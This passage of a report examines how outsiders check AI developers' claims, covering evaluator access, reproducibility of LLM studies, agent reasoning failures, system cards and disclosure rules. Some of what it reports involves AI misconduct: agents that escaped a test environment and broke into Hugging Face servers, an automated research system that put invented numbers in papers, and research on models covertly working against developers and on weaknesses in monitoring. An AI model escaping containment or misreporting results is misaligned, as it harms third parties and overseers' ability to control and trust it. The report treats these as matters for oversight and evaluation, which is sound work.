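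None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model trained on the other solutions should do worse on those 50, but this check is fairly weak. For a model with a true solve rate of 25%, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 is about 6.7 points, so only a gap of more than about 13 points could be distinguished from chance. OpenAI also receives the statements of the 50 problems and could in principle have its own mathematicians solve them.

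In April 2025, Epoch published a score for o3 far below the one its funder, OpenAI, had advertised, which is good evidence that the contract did not stop Epoch from reporting unwelcome results. But Epoch can't share the benchmark problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so other evaluators can't easily repeat its runs.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. These changes address the secrecy but do not change who owns the 300 problems. OpenAI has also commissioned harder problems.

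### What different kinds of access can test

An evaluator who has only the public interface can rerun a benchmark or try a released model on new problems, which is enough to check most published scores. But the evaluator can't find out how many attempts the company made before an announced discovery, or how much its staff helped.

Some evaluators get a model before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 and final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests on several subjects, including the feasibility of laboratory plans. Early access lets evaluators publish by launch day, but the company may then release a model that differs from the one they tested, as ARC Prize found with o3.

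Evaluators need a company's internal records to check claims about its productivity. Over 11 weeks, METR's team at Anthropic studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

This access let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with private figures. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure was above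 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

The public wording may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would probably have imagined a lower number. The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public report alone.

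Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Without access, they can sometimes check what the model produced, as mathematicians did with the proof about unit distances, but they can't find out how often it fails or whether it could repeat the result. Even when outsiders get access, the public may not learn much. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

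### The embedded assessors

Transluce's project is part of a larger programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The other three organisations are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

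NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

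Some of the terms protect the evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the project.

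Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had rejected the idea. Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day pay that much for it.

For claims about science, the choice of topic is a more serious limit than the missing Slack messages. All four projects concern alignment, safeguards or the monitoring of models, and none covers the records behind OpenAI's mathematical results. An embedded evaluator could probably review those records in a few weeks, and the findings would be much less sensitive than how OpenAI trains its models.

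### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators' access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. In a September letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and limited it to data from one week of the agents' operation.

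On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave, verbally and not in writing, was "the way I communicated with METR", and that talking to METR had been part of the job.

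The other two gave different reasons. Wang said OpenAI had objected to her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had later asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

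OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Kelvin Chan (2026) of the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

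The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may partly describe the same conduct, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an approved evaluator. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether Korbak broke a rule or whether the rule was reasonable. The worst outcome raised in the letter has not happened. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors. It is harder to know whether employees have become more cautious about what they tell METR, because an evaluator can't easily tell when someone has decided not to talk to it.

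### How long checking takes and what it costs

Epoch AI published its FrontierMath result for o3 two days after the model's release, about as fast as an independent check can be. But OpenAI had announced its own score in December, 17 weeks before Epoch's result, and during that time outsiders could not find out whether the score applied to the product.

Checks that need internal records take longer. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows that METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, more than two months after the report was issued. Its reviews of two parts of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November. The second assessed the models of 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier, and by then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

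News stories come out much faster than independent evaluations. In the superbug case, headlines about AI solving the problem appeared within a week, while New Scientist's report on the missing 2023 paper came out the following month. By the time an evaluator finishes a careful study, most people who read the original claim have probably stopped following the story. The Erdős posts were an exception because Thomas Bloom could correct them without access to OpenAI's model.

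Part of the delay is deliberate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but much less sense for a finding that a model solves fewer chemistry problems than its developer announced, because publishing that puts nobody at risk.

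Money and staff are the other constraints. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a non-profit of this kind. But it needs people who understand how companies train their newest models, and Barnes of METR says it has to compete with those companies to hire them. Apollo's project at OpenAI will take six people four months, so one team of that size could complete at most three such assessments a year.

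Companies could shorten the wait for independent checks of ordinary capability claims by giving evaluators the model a few weeks before launch and letting them publish on launch day. METR already publishes summaries of its pre-release tests, including one for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A company that announces a score for an unreleased model could also let evaluators test it and publish their results, or at least state in the announcement that nobody outside the company has tested it.

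## Attempts to replicate published studies of AI in science

Outside evaluators mostly check companies' claims, but university researchers publish thousands of papers about what language models can do. Those papers need checking too, and an experiment on a language model can become impossible to repeat within a year or two.

### Why repeating a study is hard

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a commercial model only while the company still offers that model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical abstracts with the models' retirement dates. In 42% of cases, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or would retire it within two years. Only 3% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication, so there is usually some time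 for a rerun, but not much. For example, OpenAI plans to retire the original GPT-5, which at least 170 of the papers used, on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it.

The count leaves out abstracts that mention only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", names that don't identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Outsiders can't save a copy of the earlier version, because the developers of the leading commercial models keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private.

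Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, and sent each request several times. Sarkar measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, so two five-item lists that share four items score 4/6, or 0.67. The models' average overlaps ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

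Sarkar then recalculated the ranking with random resamples of the prompts. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the leader, which had completed only three prompts, stayed first in 68%. Within ten weeks, the service that hosted the models had withdrawn four of the eight. Researchers with enough hardware could still run open models on their own, though different software might change the answers.

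Delay also makes replications less informative. If researchers successfully rerun a study on the original model two years later, they confirm what an obsolete model could do. If they use a newer model and get a different result, they can't easily tell whether the original study was wrong or the models differ.

### How many published experiments still run

The most direct count of how many studies can be reproduced comes from software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could get only 5 of those to run. It repeated experiments from each of the five up to 30 times and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of its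 own results. None of the five papers passed on every figure, two passed on most, and three failed on most.

The other papers were not necessarily wrong. Most lacked the material needed for a rerun, since 35 of the 85 papers provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. A rerun that gives a different result doesn't prove an error either. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, while the best rerun reached 56%. But the paper had not specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one.

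Another paper reported that a method of adding information to the prompt improved a model's summaries of code. In the rerun, the method made summaries of Python and PHP code worse. The original conclusion may have held for the version first tested but not for a later one. A reversal like this matters more to readers than a change of a few points in a score.

Conference reviewers had given some of the papers a badge for complete, reusable materials, but a year later about half of those papers no longer met the badge's requirements. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) found a similar problem among 104 papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities: the main code or data was accessible for only 59. Two more sets of materials became unavailable between the first check and the download because their temporary links for anonymous peer review had expired.

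Results in other fields are also hard to reproduce. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a language model to reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. On a subset that people had also reanalysed, people reached the original conclusion in 83% of studies and the model did in 95%. People recovered the original effect size, within a narrow margin, in only 28% of studies, and the model did in 40%. Some of the published papers may have been in the model's training data, which would make agreement easier. Even so, models could make this kind of check cheap enough to become routine, including for studies of AI.

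### Systems that do research by themselves

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system it said could carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper for about $15 a paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried it on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products.

The system needed more help than the announcement implied. Before it could start, the team had to write a working experiment in a special format and supply two ideas as examples. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The system checked for novelty with a simple keyword search, which classified a well-established training technique as new. Several finished papers contained invented numbers. In one experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy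 but used more computing power.

Beel and colleagues compared the system's papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They still considered the system a major advance, because each paper cost $6 to $15 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Their test covered one topic and one model, GPT-4o from May 2024. The test is good evidence that Sakana's announcement was overstated, but it provides almost no evidence about today's agents.

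### Agents that ignore their own results

Newer studies have looked at how agents reach their answers as well as whether the answers are right. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on eight kinds of task, from molecular simulations to identifying the metals dissolved in a solution. For a sample of the runs, they labelled the steps at which the agent proposed a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence or revised a belief. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the sampled runs, made untested claims in 53%, and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

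The 68% may be less bad than it sounds. It is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer runs are more likely to be included. If an agent obtained 11 results and had an independent 10% chance of ignoring each, it would ignore at least one in 69% of runs. The rate was also higher on routine procedures (82%), where the agents did best, than on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Some of the ignored results probably didn't matter for the answer. It would help to know how often human chemists ignore evidence on these tasks.

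The low rate of revision is more worrying because the agents performed worst on the tasks where revision matters most. The chance that an agent would succeed four times in a row was below 10% in identifying dissolved metals and in working out molecular structures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, did most of the labelling. On 25 runs that people also labelled, it agreed with them about 96% of the time, so using it is unlikely to have distorted the results much. But Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that "researchers annotated" the steps of 619 tasks, and readers would not guess that a model had done it.

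The other two models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from 2025. Results from three models can't support the title's general claim about "AI scientists", especially now that all three are well behind the best. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that improving the software around a model, called a scaffold, can't fix the problem by itself. But they compared only two simple kinds of scaffold, and scaffold changes tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

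*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) tested more directly whether agents use the data they receive, by altering the data behind questions about cells and genes. Some edits shuffled and renamed the data, some removed the evidence for the correct answer, and others reversed that evidence so that the data supported a different answer. Shuffling and renaming the data changed the agents' answers no more often than a rerun did. But with the evidence removed, agents built on Claude still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, although they had noticed it was missing. Reversing the evidence often did not change their answers either.

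The agents may have been relying on what they had learned in training. That is sometimes reasonable, since a biologist might also distrust one dataset that contradicted a well-known finding. But if they were, a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that an agent can analyse new data. The Claude results come from only 22 tasks, each repeated three times, so the 77% is a rough figure.

### From test scores to laboratory work

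A model that scores well on biology questions may not help someone much at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, about half could use leading language models and the web, and the rest could use only the web.

About one person in twenty in each group completed the main series of tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025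 models, but it doesn't rule out a useful one or show how much current models would help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied work done at a computer, found a much larger effect. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

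The two results are compatible. Models can supply facts and write code, but a beginner in a laboratory also needs manual skill and has to recognise when something looks wrong. But the studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to the laboratory. The evidence in medicine has the same gap, because Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on simulated cases.

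### Time saved and time people think they saved

Most evidence about whether AI speeds up scientists comes from asking them. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) gives the sample as 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

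Saving seven hours of a 42-hour week, or a sixth, is plausible, but saving time on some tasks doesn't necessarily produce more discoveries. Many of the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was less helpful in the laboratory.

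Scientists' expectations are even weaker evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three work for OpenAI at least part-time, and the scientists they surveyed had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics. Scientists who doubted that AI was useful would have been less likely to sign up.

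The best-known study comparing perceived and measured time savings from AI tested programmers, not scientists. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%). Their error of about 40 percentage points was far larger than the total saving the scientists estimated. The scientists do different work and used newer models, though, so their error could be a different size.

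METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the work where AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder.

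METR released the data, so outsiders could analyse it. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers may therefore have been too optimistic on average but still had some idea of where AI would help.

The wording of a survey question matters too. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Both can be true, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart matters little to the project and nobody would have built it by hand. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains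 in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) used a design that avoids the problem of people holding back tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models on one engineering task, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it. Scientists could use the same design for tasks such as analysing a dataset or planning an experiment.

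### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reports that AI fails need the same checks as reports that it succeeds. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The team tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle, gradually making each one bigger.

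One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the solution method did not help much.

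The Guardian put the phrase "complete accuracy collapse" in its headline, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". Within days, other researchers found problems with the tests. The most serious concerned a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people must cross by boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models still got zero for not solving it. That mistake doesn't explain all the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves.

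Another objection, made by Alex Lawsen in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was that the models were running out of space for their answers. Lawsen argued that they could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if they were allowed to write a short program instead of listing every move. The objection is good for 15 disks but weak for 10, which would take about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at roughly ten per move, well below the limit of 64,000. Lawsen had written the comment with Claude partly as a joke, and it contained errors, but many people shared it as a serious refutation.

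The scoring also makes a small, constant error rate look like a sudden collapse in ability, because an answer with even one wrong move is marked wrong. A model with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each move would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% of the time with 10 disks and practically never with 15.

Marcus replied to the critics that ordinary computer programs solve the Tower of Hanoi easily, so an intelligent machine should be able to follow the steps reliably. It is fair to require this of a model that will work unattended, but saying that a model is unreliable is different from saying that its reasoning is an illusion.

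The closest thing to a replication is *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 paper by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain. They found that models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But when the team used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models handled more than 100 pairs. Apple's main result on the Tower of Hanoi therefore held up for models of that period, but its main result on river crossings depended largely on a faulty test.

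In November 2025, a team led by the company Cognizant solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The team asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time and took votes among repeated answers. It also gave the model the method, so this tested reliable execution rather than the ability to work out a solution. Nobody seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on all four of Apple's puzzles. But those models can write and run code, which makes the Tower of Hanoi trivial, and GPT-6 Astra has scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also require long sequences of moves. The results in Apple's 2025 paper are badly out of date as evidence about current models.

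### The paper that MIT disavowed

Rerunning an experiment doesn't help if the original data can't be trusted. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT released a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that the most productive scientists nearly doubled their output, while the least productive third gained little.

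These were unusually strong results on a question that many economists cared about. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, and David Autor, another leading MIT economist, praised the paper in The Wall Street Journal before anyone had independently checked the data. Autor said he was "floored". Because the company was anonymous, outsiders could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place.

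In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. In May, after an internal review, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and the journal considering it. MIT did not publish the review, citing student privacy, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

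The disavowal removes one study, including its 44% figure, from the evidence on whether AI helps materials scientists. It doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Even with sound data, the paper would have been weak evidence about chatbots, because the tool it described was a graph neural network, not a language model. This kind of program represents a material as a network of connected atoms and proposes new structures with the properties a scientist wants.

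## What developers disclose, voluntarily and by law

Outsiders struggled to check the MIT paper partly because its author never named the company. AI developers similarly decide with every release, within a few legal limits, which facts about a test to disclose.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers attach a one- or two-page document to every trained model. It would explain what the model was for, how the developer had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender.

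The documents later became much longer and focused more on risk. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages on the model's dangers. In the accompanying technical report, it withheld the model's size, training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

System cards now also contain many science tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has one chapter on beneficial abilities, such as medicinal chemistry and genomics, and another on severe risks, which includes a test on the shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic puts a similar test in its chapter on biological weapons. A high score suggests that a model could help with gene therapy but also raises safety concerns, so a company may hope for a high or a low score depending on whether it is measuring benefits or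 risks.

### One science test in a system card

BioMysteryBench, in Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026, is a typical example. The model receives unprocessed data and must work out, for instance, which gene the researchers had disabled or which virus had infected a sample. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3% on problems that human experts had solved and 44.1% on those they had not. The table compares what Anthropic discloses in its sections on this test and on HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 conversations about health.

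| | BioMysteryBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Tools and network limits, but no prompt | Public questions, no tools, no customised system prompt |
| Attempts | No number | Average of five |
| Grader | No name | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Human baseline | Problems split by whether experts solved them, but no human score | None |
| Uncertainty | "Within the noise" of earlier scores, but no size for the noise | 95% confidence interval |
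| Outside review | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The BioMysteryBench section contains some useful details. Anthropic gave the rival models from OpenAI and Google at least as much network access as Claude, and it reported that its older Opus 5 beat Mythos 5.1 on both groups of problems. But it doesn't say there how many experts tried each problem or for how long, so a "Human Difficult" problem could be one that a whole team failed to solve in a week or one that a single person failed to solve in an afternoon.

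Readers can partly reconstruct the missing numbers from the scores, though they shouldn't have to. Each of the six scores on the difficult problems (51.8%, 44.7%, 44.1%, 39.4%, 32.9% and 28.8%) matches a whole number of successes out of 170. That would fit 17 problems with ten attempts each, or 34 with five. If there were 17 problems, the standard error of Mythos 5.1's score would be between about 4 and 12 points, depending on how consistently the model solves the same ones. Opus 5's lead of 7.7 points would be 13 successes out of 170, which might easily be luck.

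The same card has a much fuller account of Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded 77.8% of the time on average, solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once in three tries, and solved 73.1% on all three. It also explains that its scores for two older models are about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard because the leaderboard counts runs that produced nothing as failures. Anthropic could also have given the number of biology problems and attempts without revealing any of the questions.

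### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the data and computing used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. A company earns a point for disclosing enough information about a practice, whether or not the practice is a good one.

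The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. Most companies disclosed a wide range of evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers had little way to tell whether contamination had inflated a company's test scores.

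The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025, mostly because the index covered different companies. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new and scored between 14 and 32, and several of 2024's better scorers were no longer included. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, adds that the researchers made several indicators stricter, which might explain some of the remaining fall.

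Some companies did become more secretive, though. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, far more than the others. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

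Technical reports for open models have similar gaps. Of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined, only one disclosed all three of the data mixture, the amount of training text and the computing power. Anyone can download these models, but the download doesn't show how the developer made or tested them.

### Reports on dangerous abilities

In 2025, critics complained that most companies' safety reports did not explain why the test results supported the conclusion that a model was safe. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of its threshold or what result would have crossed it. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six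 multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

Critics also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same version. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on another research test, then recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. The critics picked striking examples, so they don't show how common large understatements were. Allowing several attempts is also fairer when testing for some dangers than for others, since a hacker can see immediately which attempt worked, while someone growing a virus may have to wait weeks.

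Companies responded mainly by assuming that a model was dangerous without waiting for proof. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that it was needed. A company that makes this assumption no longer needs a low test score to show that the model is safe, but it still has to show that its safeguards work and that the model is below the next threshold.

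Anthropic's September 2026 card explains its thresholds. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic admits some uncertainty about this. On a test of its ability to run covert influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk level. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. That reasoning may be sound, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had said before the test what it would do with such a score.

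Outside testing has also become more detailed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's model for 18 days before delivering its final report four days before the release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The group had access to a version without biological safeguards, because a public version may refuse to answer and so appear less capable than it is. An early version with only some of the safeguards switched off rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests.

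The argument about explanations continues. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

### Three reporting standards

Researchers have written standards that would fill many of these gaps. In August 2025, after consulting 23 experts, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on it. They also state which results would have changed their conclusion, information that critics had found missing from the reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard comes with a three-page template.

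TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, is a checklist for medical studies that use language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and which ones apply depends on the type of study. Authors have to identify the model and version, describe the prompts and explain how people judged the output. A study that followed it could not name only "ChatGPT", without a version, as many biomedical abstracts do.

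Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 specialists to design Evaluation Cards, which cover every kind of test. The cards trace each score to a particular benchmark, part of that benchmark and scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to its accuracy on MATH-500 as measured by Artificial Analysis. Software fills in the cards from public databases, so a card can exist even if the developer does nothing, but it can't include facts that nobody has published.

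TRIPOD-LLM has the best chance of being widely adopted, because medical journals already ask authors for similar checklists and can reject a paper that lacks one. AI companies can publish launch posts without a journal editor's approval. None of the leading developers appears to have committed to STREAM or to filling in its own Evaluation Cards, and Reuel and colleagues describe most earlier reporting formats as proposals that have not been put into practice.

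### What the law requires

Governments can require disclosure, but so far they have mostly done so for safety. None of these laws and agreements sets a general rule that a company's claims about chemistry or mathematics must be accurate.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | A report to the EU's AI Office on each model that poses systemic risk |
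| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
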